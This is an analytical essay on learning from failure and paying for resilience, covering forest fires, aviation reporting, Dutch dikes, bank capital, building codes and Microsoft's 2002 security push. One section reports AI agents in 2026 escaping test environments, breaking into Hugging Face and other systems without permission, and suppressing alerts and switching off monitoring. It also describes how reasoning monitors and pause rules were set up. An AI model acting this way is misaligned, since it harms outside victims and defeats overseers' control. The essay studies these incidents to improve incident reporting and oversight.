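Wildavsky used jogging as an example. A jogger is more likely to have a heart attack during a run than while sitting at home, but regular running lowers the risk over the whole week. He opposed the demand for "trial without error", meaning that nobody may try something until they can prove it harmless, because often the only way to find the errors is to try.

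Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, coined the word "antifragile" for things that improve under shocks instead of merely surviving them. In *Antifragile* (2012), he gives the example of restaurants. Many fail, and the survivors and newcomers learn from those failures, which improves the industry's food but doesn't help the owners who went bankrupt.

Taleb also pointed out that harm often grows faster than the shock that causes it. If damage grows with the square of a shock's size, ten shocks of size 1 do 10 units of damage, while one shock of size 10 does 100. The ten small shocks are therefore better, as long as they replace the large one. If the large one still comes, the total damage is 110 units.

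### OpenAI's version of the argument

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* applies similar reasoning to AI. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, people could learn little about it from earlier systems, so the best practice was to treat those systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and people can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls releasing them one after another "iterative deployment". It also says it may limit a risky model to trusted users, or release only the model's outputs.

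Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He thought OpenAI's post tilted the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This repeats Wildavsky's dispute about the burden of proof, but here one company would be experimenting on everyone else.

A trial can also start smaller. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a few of the company's own staff a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. As Wildavsky would have expected, staff use revealed problems that nobody had anticipated, and it did so without involving the public.

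In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that certain safety standards should come first if it could not meet them without slowing the growth of capabilities. It also asked for mandatory national rules. The company still uses iterative deployment, but it now gives more weight to anticipating harms.

### Why small fires can prevent large ones

Forest fires are a well-known case of small failures preventing large ones. In 1935, the US Forest Service told its crews to put out every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. In the dry ponderosa pine forests of the American Southwest, fires had burned along the ground every few years or decades. They killed seedlings and burned up fallen needles and branches, while the thick-barked adult trees survived. Once crews put these fires out, young trees crowded in under the old ones, and later fires could climb them into the crowns and kill the old trees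 too.

Rangers in Yosemite National Park have let many lightning fires burn in the Illilouette Creek basin since the early 1970s. The fire ecologist Brandon Collins and colleagues reported in 2009 that new fires there rarely spread into ground that had burned in the previous nine years, unless the weather was extreme.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Yellowstone's lodgepole pine forests naturally have severe fires at intervals of a century or more. After the fires of 1988 affected more than a third of the park, the ecologists William Romme and Don Despain found evidence of fires on a similar scale around 1700, long before anyone fought fires there.

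The shrublands of southern California are a disputed case. In 1983, the geographer Richard Minnich compared them with shrublands across the border in Mexico, where people mostly let fires burn, and concluded that fire suppression had made the Californian fires larger. But in 1999, Jon Keeley and colleagues found that Californian shrubland fires had not become larger since 1910, and that large fires did not depend on old vegetation. Strong, dry winds can drive a fire through young growth too.

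Small fires protect a forest when they burn the fuel the next fire would need, even if nobody learns anything from them. An AI failure, however, leaves the flaw that caused it in place. If people tolerate the failure without fixing the flaw, they suffer the harm and gain no protection.

### Learning the wrong lesson

Learning from small failures can also leave people more exposed to a large one. In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle described how this can happen, using a model forest on a grid. Each square is empty or holds a tree, and a spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. If the trees are placed at random, the forester does best by filling about 59% of the squares. Above that density, most of the trees are connected, and a single spark can burn nearly all of them.

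A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by filling almost the whole grid with trees and concentrating the firebreaks where sparks are common. Carlson and Doyle called the result "highly optimized tolerance". The forest withstands the sparks she expected, but much of it can burn if the pattern changes or a firebreak has a gap.

A simpler version shows the size of the trade-off. A forester has 100 hectares and nine firebreaks, which divide the land into ten plots, and a fire burns one whole plot. Nine in ten sparks land in the 10 hectares beside a road. She can make all the plots equal, or cut the roadside into five plots of 2 hectares and the rest into five of 18:

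| Layout | Average fire, sparks mostly by the road | Average fire, sparks equally likely anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal plots | 10 hectares | 10 hectares |
| Plots adjusted to past sparks | 3.6 hectares | 16.4 hectares |

Her experience with roadside fires cuts the average loss by almost two-thirds, until lightning starts fires elsewhere. Similarly, a bank that has dealt with hundreds of clumsy AI scams may move its staff to the branches where they happened and leave nobody to watch the payment system. Both would do better to keep some protection in places that have never been hit.

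### Accidents that learning does not stop

Charles Perrow doubted that learning could ever make some systems safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the operators did not plan and may not be able to see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff can improvise when something goes wrong.

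Experience helps so little because parts can fail in so many combinations. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might fail together. If an accident leads engineers to fix one pair, 4,949 remain. If they add five safety devices, they create 510 new pairs. Most pairs are harmless, but nobody can test them all.

Perrow and Wildavsky drew opposite conclusions from the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Days later, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought it confirmed that accidents are part of life. Perrow agreed that accidents are part of life, but concluded that people should give up nuclear power because some of its accidents would do too much damage. He was willing to tolerate airlines and keep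 improving them.

Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" because firms are putting fast, unpredictable AI agents into systems where Perrow already expected accidents. He warns that learning from them could become too expensive for a firm or even a country. If he is right, firms should learn what they can from each accident and also loosen the coupling, for example by limiting an agent's orders as described earlier. Such limits give people time to react to a failure they have never seen before. Lodge (2009) also observes that different technologies need different organisational responses to their inevitable accidents.

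### How pilots report their mistakes

For people to learn from a failure, someone has to see it and report it to those who can use the information. The damage has to stay limited. Investigators have to be able to trace the cause, and someone then has to change something in response.

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

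In 1976, the American aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to admit mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send in about 100,000 reports a year, and NASA has received more than two million.

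Flying has become far safer since then. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Reporting can explain only part of this improvement, because aircraft, training and instruments that warn of high ground also got better.

Even this system fails when nobody acts on the information. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had been less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. Helicopters kept flying the same route even though, in 85 of those cases, the aircraft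 had been within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

### Did anyone learn from the AI failures of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed other cases of their models acting on outside systems without permission.

The early signs did not reach the people who needed them. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for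 weaknesses*, an independent researcher later found that the agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. He believes catching this in May could have prevented the July attack.

People could not have got the warning from gradual public release either, because the model behind most of the attack was for internal research only and the public had no earlier experience with it.

Reporting was slow in several cases. The table uses OpenAI's account and two versions of a news agency timeline, Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* and Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026):

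| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who made it public, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | from 11 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police from an Anthropic model | 18 July | Anthropic, 9 October | 83 days |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 98 days |
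| Google model's break-ins at three companies | May | Google, after a newspaper inquiry, 18 September | at least 110 days |

Some of these delays may be due to the time the companies took to discover what had happened. One company's disclosure can also help others know where to look for problems. Anthropic disclosed a fault in a contractor's test environment on 30 July, and Meta reported a related incident six days later.

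Outsiders still don't know how many failures there were. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had told his office about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that no court has tested the claims and that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding details that people need to analyse and prevent such incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

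Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, mentions an account that puts the number of incidents across the industry in the tens of thousands. The companies evidently need a common definition of an incident before anyone can tell whether incidents are becoming rarer.

The known damage was small. According to IBTimes UK, which cites the company, the only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets. The Australian portal held no personal information, and the Philadelphia tip went to spam. Some of that was luck, but Hugging Face was also able to detect and stop the attack, which a small hospital might not have managed.

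Investigators could trace the July attack largely because OpenAI had records of what its agents had done. Attacks are harder to trace without such records. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, found attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled the work of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently say whose they were.

### What changed, and what did not

After the attack, OpenAI paused some training and changed its monitoring. It now requires software to watch the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and the software alerts staff when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents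 breached Hugging Face. But it improved the monitors using what it learned from its investigation, so this is weak evidence of how well they would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

A fairer test came on 20 September, when another agent allegedly left its test environment. According to the California complaint, OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. Detection had improved a great deal since May, but the response had not kept up. In October, OpenAI also reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

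Outside review increased as well. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how its models had behaved, and they published their own report in August. This is better than a company investigating itself, but OpenAI could still choose not to invite anyone next time.

Governments have mostly asked developers to report incidents. In October, a new White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that federal agencies then published voluntary practices on how to prepare for and respond to incidents. In Europe, OpenAI had to report the July attack and did so, but Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warns that similar incidents may fall outside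 the rules.

California and New York have gone further than Congress. Tam's *United States* describes a California law that already requires large developers to report critical incidents, and several federal bills that have not passed. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. California has also enacted a framework for independent testers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November the governor proposed making independent testing compulsory and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. Those proposals are not yet law.

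AI companies still lack an equivalent of NASA's system, where people can report a near miss to someone who won't punish them and will warn everyone else. Without one, being open about failures is risky, and California has used OpenAI's own published findings against it in its complaint. Under an aviation-style system, the state could still sue over a break-in, because the pilots' protection doesn't cover accidents. But an engineer who sees an agent test the limits of its environment, as happened in May, could report it safely.

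### When the first serious failure is too large

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors. Wildavsky and Weiner conceded in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that where the slightest mistake could spread into a catastrophe, people have to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Taleb makes a similar exception for ruin. All three answer the objection by proposing to keep each trial small, but this works only if people can tell beforehand how far the damage could spread.

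The danger also depends on whether people learn faster than the technology changes. Suppose there are 50 small AI incidents a year, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of growing into a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 39%. If people learn enough to halve the number of incidents every year, it falls to 10%. But if each incident's chance of growing into a disaster also doubles every year because models become more capable, the ten-year chance is 41%, even though incidents are very rare by the end of that period.

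Another objection is that the people hurt by small failures never agreed to take part. Hugging Face, for example, did not volunteer to be part of a lesson for OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Payment and disclosure after an attack can help the victim, but they are not consent. Developers can avoid part of the problem by learning from their own staff and from organisations that agree to be test targets, though whether the remaining risk is fair is a larger question.

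People can also explain a warning away. The political scientist Scott Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the American military had often treated near misses with nuclear weapons as proof that its safeguards worked. After the July attack, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that the security expert Marcus Hutchins saw OpenAI's announcement as publicity first and an apology second. Other critics blamed ordinary security lapses.

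The critics may be partly right, but they can act before settling the matter. Better isolation and monitoring help whether the main problem was a dangerous model or a careless company. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record makes AI harms easier to deal with. Such a record would also leave less room for convenient explanations. Companies can reduce that room further by deciding in advance what they will do after an incident, as with OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

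## What did earlier societies pay for resilience, and what did they get?

Reporting a near miss takes a pilot half an hour. Raising a country's dikes or requiring every bank to raise more money from its shareholders costs far more, but governments have done both after disasters. American cities paid for safer buildings and wiring, and Microsoft once stopped work on Windows for two months to look for security flaws. Enough records survive from all of these efforts to compare the money and time spent with the results.

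### Dutch dikes after 1953

On 1 February 1953, a storm drove the North Sea through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands. The flood killed more than 1,800 people, covered over 150,000 hectares and broke the dikes in 67 places (van Dantzig, 1956, *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*). The damage equalled a tenth of the country's GDP (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014, *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*).

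Engineers had traditionally built each dike to withstand the highest flood anyone had seen there. The government's Delta Committee asked van Dantzig to find a better rule. He started from tide records at Hook of Holland, which showed that, for very high water, every extra 75 centimetres or so makes a flood level ten times less likely. No height is completely safe, so a country has to decide how high to build its dikes.

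Write h for the height added to a dike, p₀ for the yearly chance of a flood at its present height, and α for how quickly that chance falls as the dike rises. After the work, the yearly chance is p₀e^(−αh). If a flood would destroy goods worth V, the average loss is p₀Ve^(−αh) a year. At a discount rate of δ, all future losses together are worth that amount divided by δ. If each unit of height costs k, the country's total bill is

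kh + p₀Ve^(−αh) ÷ δ.

The bill is lowest when one more unit of height costs exactly as much as it saves. It costs k and saves αp₀Ve^(−αh) ÷ δ. Setting the two equal and solving for h gives the best height to add:

h* = (1/α) × ln(αp₀V ÷ (δk)).

Van Dantzig applied the formula to his most cautious figures. The dikes stood at 4.25 metres, with a 0.38% chance of flooding each year. Raising them by another metre cost 42 million guilders, and α was 2.6 per metre. He valued the goods behind the dikes at 10 billion guilders and doubled that to allow for human lives and other things without a price. With a discount rate of 2%, after subtracting economic growth, the formula gives an extra 2.1 metres. Allowing for the sinking of the land brought the total height to 6.73 metres. He thought it too pessimistic to assume the worst about everything at once, and settled on roughly 6 metres.

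Because of the logarithm, errors in the value of the goods behind the dike have relatively little effect on the best height. If the goods are worth twice as much as van Dantzig assumed, the dike should be only 27 centimetres higher, and even a tenfold error changes the height by less than 90 centimetres. The formula is much more sensitive to α. If each metre of dike did half as much to reduce the chance of a flood, the best addition would be 3.7 metres instead of 2.1.

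The Dutch gave up money and some of their coast for protection from floods. The committee advised closing four of the six sea arms in the delta, which would have ended tidal fishing there. After protests from fishers and conservationists, the government agreed in the 1970s to build a barrier across the Eastern Scheldt that closes only in storms, although it cost more than a dam. Flood protection now costs about €1.5 billion a year, which was roughly 0.2% of GDP when Eijgenraam and colleagues were writing.

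No flood on the scale of 1953 has struck since, but this is weaker evidence for the flood defences than it sounds. The law allows a yearly flood chance of between one in 1,250 and one in 10,000 for most of the large protected areas. Even an area with a one-in-100 chance, far less protection than the Dutch standard requires, has a 55% chance of going sixty years without a flood. In 1995 the rivers reached the tops of the dikes, some of which did not meet the legal standard, and more than 250,000 people left their homes.

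Decades later, Eijgenraam's *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong". Van Dantzig had kept the chance of a flood the same after each round of dike building. But in a growing economy the same flood destroys more every decade, and the Dutch economy had grown fivefold since 1953. The chance of a flood should therefore keep falling, to hold the average yearly loss within a steady range.

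In 2008, a second Delta Committee proposed to make up for this growth by raising the standards tenfold everywhere, at a cost of €11.5 billion. Eijgenraam and colleagues instead worked out the costs and benefits for each of the 53 large areas protected by a ring of dikes. They found that raising the standards was worthwhile in only three regions, at a cost of €3.7 billion. Those improvements would cut expected flood damage by about €200 million a year at first and €400 million a year by 2050. The investments they advised postponing would have returned only about 1% in their first year. Their plan cost €7.8 billion less than the committee's, while the research behind it cost the government around €4 million and other organisations several million more.

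The €7.8 billion is a saving compared with a plan that nobody had carried out, and the recommended standards are themselves uncertain. In the team's simulations, the top of the likely range for a given area was on average five times the bottom. The ranking of areas was more reliable, and it unexpectedly showed the greatest need along the rivers, where floodwater would be deepest, rather than on the coast. Parliament accepted the approach unanimously, and new standards took effect in 2017.

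This calculation relied on a steady relationship between spending and safety, which AI planners lack. Van Dantzig had fifty years of tide records and no adversary looking for the weakest dike. Even so, the highest floods in his records tended to lie above the line that fitted the ordinary ones, perhaps because a different kind of storm had caused them. People who estimate the chance of an AI disaster from small incidents could underestimate it for a similar reason, and would have far fewer records to reveal the error. The Dutch practice of regularly testing defences and revising the standard is easier to copy than the formula.

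### Bank capital after 2008

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed how little loss many banks could absorb. A bank funds its loans partly with shareholders' money, called capital, and partly with deposits and other borrowing. It has to repay depositors and lenders in full, but shareholders get only what is left. Suppose a bank has 100 in loans, funded by 4 of capital and 96 of borrowing. If it loses 5, it can no longer repay everyone, and anyone who suspects this has reason to withdraw their money before others do. If it had started with 10 of capital, the same loss would have left 5, and it could still have repaid everyone. The bank lends out its capital like its other money, rather than keeping it as cash in a vault.

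A bank's capital also protects other banks. If a bank with 100 in assets and 4 in capital loses 1, it has to sell about 24 of its remaining 99 in assets to restore its old ratio of capital to assets. A bank with 10 in capital has to sell only 9. When many banks sell at once, prices fall and cause further losses at banks that had made no mistakes.

In 2010, the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the major economies set common standards, agreed that banks should normally hold common shareholders' capital equal to at least 7% of their assets, including a buffer, up from a minimum of 2%. Supervisors weight the assets by risk, so a government bond counts for much less than a business loan.

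Borrowers were likely to pay for much of this. The Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010) assumed that banks would pass on the whole cost to borrowers. Each extra percentage point of capital would then raise interest on loans by 0.13 percentage points, discourage some investment and lower output by 0.09%. In an economy with a GDP of $85,000 per person, that is about $77 per person a year. New rules on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash when people want it back, would lower output by a further 0.08%.

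The expected benefit was fewer crises. The Basel Committee found that a typical country had a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years, or a 4 to 5% chance each year. The median estimate of the output lost to a crisis, added up over all the years affected, was 63% of one year's GDP. Lowering the yearly chance of a crisis by one percentage point is therefore worth about 0.6% of GDP a year. By the earlier break-even formula, a point of capital pays for itself if it lowers that chance by only 0.14 percentage points.

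The benefit gets smaller as banks get safer. In the committee's models, raising capital from 7% to 8% prevented three times as many crises as raising it from 10% to 11%. Suppose the step to 8% lowers the yearly chance by 1.5 points and the step to 11% lowers it by 0.5. The table shows what each is worth a year, using two of the committee's estimates of how much a crisis costs:

| Step | Cost in output | Benefit if a crisis costs 63% of GDP | Benefit if a crisis costs 19% of GDP |
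|---|---|---|---|
| From 7% to 8% | 0.09% | 0.95% | 0.29% |
| From 10% to 11% | 0.09% | 0.32% | 0.10% |

Nobody has settled which loss estimate is right. The lower figure, 19%, is based on the assumption that the economy eventually catches up with its old path. The median estimate from studies that allow for permanent damage is 158%. The committee admitted that researchers may exaggerate the losses by treating an unsustainable boom as normal growth. Its estimate of costs was cautious, however, because the committee assumed that a safer bank would still have to pay its shareholders a return of nearly 15%. If the return were 10%, the extra interest would fall by almost half.

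Later reviews have mostly supported the decision. Angelini, Clerc and colleagues (2015) found in *Basel III* that the economic costs were considerably below the benefits. They took the benefits from the Basel Committee's 2010 report, so their study is independent evidence only about costs. In 2019, the committee reviewed newer research and concluded that its first report might have understated the net benefits. Its 2022 evaluation found that banks had become more resilient without clear signs of serious harm to lending. In both reviews the committee was assessing rules it had written, but it had much more data than in 2010.

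In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed with reported capital of about 12%. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which the capital rules gave little weight because they were almost certain to pay out. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value. By the end of 2022 those losses were nearly as large as the shareholders' money, but the rules let the bank leave them out of its reported capital. On 9 March, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and they had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. That month the Swiss government also had to arrange for a rival to rescue Credit Suisse, even though it had reported capital of around 14%.

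The danger of relying on capital alone was known by 2010, when the G24, a group of developing countries, noted in a policy brief that threats to a bank's solvency usually begin with pressure on its liquidity (G24, 2010). The United States nevertheless relaxed liquidity and other rules for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size in 2019. The bank failures of 2023 did not become a crisis like that of 2008. Stronger capital at other banks probably helped, but the American government also promised to repay every depositor at two of the failed banks, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

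Like resilience to AI, bank capital helps whatever caused the loss, so a bank doesn't need to predict which borrowers will fail. But capital can absorb only financial losses. An AI developer with large reserves or good insurance could compensate a hospital after an attack, but the money would not bring back the patient records. Judging hospitals or AI companies by one figure could also mislead, since Silicon Valley Bank was well above its required capital ratio while its bonds were ruining it.

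### Fire, electricity and building codes

Zaremba uses fire and electricity as his models for AI resilience. Fire burned cities down until societies built hydrant networks, set up fire departments and wrote building codes. Electricity killed workers and bystanders until people insulated wires, set up testing bodies and wrote the National Electrical Code. He doesn't say what these measures cost, and he presents the history as fairly smooth progress.

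Cities moved toward fire-resistant building unevenly. London banned thatched roofs after a fire in 1212, yet most of its houses were still timber when the Great Fire of 1666 destroyed about 13,000 of them. Parliament then required brick or stone. After the Chicago fire of 1871, city leaders wanted to ban new wooden buildings, but working-class homeowners protested that they couldn't afford brick, and the council exempted large areas. Another fire destroyed about 800 buildings in 1874. Chicago accepted stricter rules only after insurance companies threatened to leave.

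Insurers were even more important to electrical safety. They were already writing wiring rules in 1881 and 1882, when Thomas Edison was preparing to open his Pearl Street power station in Manhattan. In 1894, they funded the start of Underwriters Laboratories, which Zaremba describes as an independent testing body, because they wanted to know which equipment would start fires. By 1895, the United States had five competing wiring codes, and the National Electrical Code replaced them in 1897. The country therefore had agreed on basic rules within 15 years of Pearl Street's opening, but better protection took much longer. The code began to require ground-fault interrupters, which cut the current when it leaks through a person's body, only in the late 1960s and 1970s.

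American homes still have tens of thousands of electrical fires a year, which kill several hundred people. Zaremba's remark that a child can safely flip a switch is fair, since hardly anyone now thinks electricity is too dangerous to use. But nobody kept the records needed to say how much codes, better materials, and faster fire engines each contributed to the improvement.

Modern building codes offer better figures. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) estimates how much Americans save by preparing for floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires:

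| Measure | Saved per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Adopting current building codes | $11 |
| Federal grants for protection | $6 |
| Building above the code | $4 |
| Strengthening existing private buildings | $4 |
| Strengthening roads, power and water systems | $4 |

Current building codes add only about 1% to construction costs compared with 1990 codes. The International Code Council's *NIBS releases study on value of mitigation* puts the return on each dollar spent at $6 for floods, $10 for hurricanes and $12 for earthquakes. The council writes the model codes, so it had reason to publicise the result.

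The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018) computes these ratios by modeling the damage a building would suffer over its life with and without a measure. The cost is the extra money needed at the start. The benefit is the present value, at a discount rate of 2.2%, of the avoided losses, which include deaths, injuries, repairs, temporary housing and interrupted business.

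The choice of discount rate makes a large difference because the savings arrive over decades. Suppose stronger connections between roof and walls add $1,000 to the price of a house and reduce its average losses by $300 a year for 75 years. At 2.2%, the savings are worth nearly $11,000 today, a benefit-cost ratio of about 11 to 1. At 7%, the rate the federal budget office was then using for such decisions, they are worth about $4,260, and the ratio falls to just over 4 to 1. The measure is still worthwhile at 7%, but it would not be if it returned only $2 per dollar spent at 2.2%.

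ENR's *Adopting Latest Codes Helps Mitigate Natural Hazards, Study Says* (2019) explains that the 11 to 1 ratio is relative to places that still use codes from the 1990s. It is an average over almost thirty years of improvements, and the next improvement may well return less. Building above the code saves only $4 per dollar spent. Some of the other ratios depend heavily on how researchers value a life. For example, avoided deaths, injuries and trauma make up $62 billion of the $70 billion in benefits from federal grants against wind damage.

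AI developers could adopt similar testing bodies and codes, and might do so faster than builders. In a city that replaces 1% of its buildings a year, a new code covers only 18% of them after two decades, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. Hospitals and water companies are more like the city because they keep old software for many years. The bigger difference is in incentives. Fire insurers paid when a building burned, so they had reason to demand safe wiring. Victims of an AI-enabled attack can't always trace the model, and much of the damage may fall on people its developer has no duty to compensate.

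### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In July 2001, a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. In January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees that when faced with a choice between new features and security, "we need to choose security", according to Computerworld's *Gates updates customers on Trustworthy Computing*.

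The company had already tried this on a smaller scale late in 2001, when engineers working on .NET, its platform for building applications, stopped adding features to look for flaws. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) describes them fixing bugs and adding extra defences. The Windows team then adopted a similar plan, which Microsoft's director of security assurance explained in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January, a handful of staff trained 8,500 colleagues in a room that held 950. From 1 February, everyone who contributed to Windows stopped normal development. They listed the ways an attacker might get in, reviewed code, attacked their own software and switched off features that most users didn't need. Each file in Windows had a named developer who had to sign a statement that it was secure.

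The work took nearly twice the 30 days Microsoft had planned and cost more than $100 million, according to CRN's *Gates Issues Security Progress Report*. Lipner thought that figure was "probably on the low end", MCP Magazine's *Microsoft Exec* (2002) reports. He estimated the effort at 1,400 to 1,500 years of work. At $100 million, that is only about $70,000 per engineer per year, with nothing left to cover lost sales. Even so, Microsoft could easily afford it. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) compares the cost with the company's net income of $1.5 billion in a single quarter.

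The delay also affected customers. Microsoft had hoped to ship Windows .NET Server by the end of 2001, but it came out in April 2003 as Windows Server 2003. eWeek's *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server--Again* shows that the schedule had slipped before the security work began, so that work explains only part of the delay. Some customers had paid in advance for future upgrades, and in Internet News' *No Windows Server Shipped Before Its Time*, a Microsoft manager admits that the uncertain release dates made the prepayment programme less valuable to them. Other product teams, including those for Office and the SQL Server database, also stopped for a month or two each.

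Many outsiders doubted that anything would change. Schneier wrote in February 2002 that he couldn't tell whether the memo signaled a real change or was just marketing. He had some reason to be suspicious, since a Microsoft vice president had claimed a few months earlier that Windows XP was free of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, and researchers had then found one.

The results were good by Microsoft's own count. In its first 320 days on sale, Windows Server 2003 needed nine security bulletins rated critical or important, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server. Such counts are a rough measure, because Microsoft decides what goes into a bulletin and how serious it is, one bulletin can cover several flaws, and researchers may have spent more time on one product than on the other. Microsoft later conceded that security is hard to measure and that a count of flaws was its only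 concrete figure.

In August 2003, the Blaster worm exploited a flaw that was still in Windows Server 2003 after two months of review. But the engineers had built the system with a compiler option that detects many buffer overflows while a program is running and barely slows the program down. When Blaster attacked Windows Server 2003, the option made the targeted service shut down instead of running the worm's code, so the worm did not spread there as it did on Windows XP and Windows 2000.

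In January 2003, the Slammer worm spread around the world in about ten minutes through a flaw in SQL Server that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, because many users hadn't installed the patch. After the Blaster worm, Microsoft made its security push a permanent process, required for every important product. A Microsoft security executive told Slashdot readers in 2006 that teams used to ask for exemptions because of competitive pressure or promised release dates, but that such requests had become rare.

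Of the four cases, this is the closest to AI, because the developer itself accepted a delay to make its product safer. It also complicates the history of computer worms in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Microsoft produced one of the better operating systems they credit by holding back a product for a while, without any government ordering it to.

Microsoft had less to lose from waiting than an AI company does. More than nine in ten personal computers ran Windows, and customers couldn't easily switch within two months. OpenAI's executives said that the company's pause in September 2026 had weakened its position against rivals. Microsoft's engineers could also read the Windows source code and correct a faulty line. Nobody can yet read an AI model's billions of parameters in the same way, and training a model to stop one kind of misbehaviour may leave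 related kinds in place. A pause of the same length would therefore probably improve an AI model less than Microsoft's improved Windows, though it could improve the ordinary software around the model just as much, including the test environments that agents escaped from in 2026.

### Comparing the four

| | Dutch dikes | Bank capital | Building codes | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Flood of 1953, over 1,800 deaths | Crisis of 2007–2009 | Repeated fires, storms and earthquakes | Worms of 2001 |
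| Given up | About €1.5 billion a year in recent times | 0.09% of output per point of capital | About 1% of construction costs | Over $100 million and two months' work by 8,500 people |
| Gained | No comparable flood since | 0.2% to 0.6% of output for each point off the yearly chance of a crisis | $11 saved per dollar, compared with 1990s codes | 9 serious bulletins instead of 40 |
| Main doubt | Efficient standards uncertain by a factor of five | How long the damage from a crisis lasts | The discount rate and the value of lives | The company counted its own flaws |
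| Who paid first | Taxpayers | Banks, then borrowers | Builders and buyers | The developer |

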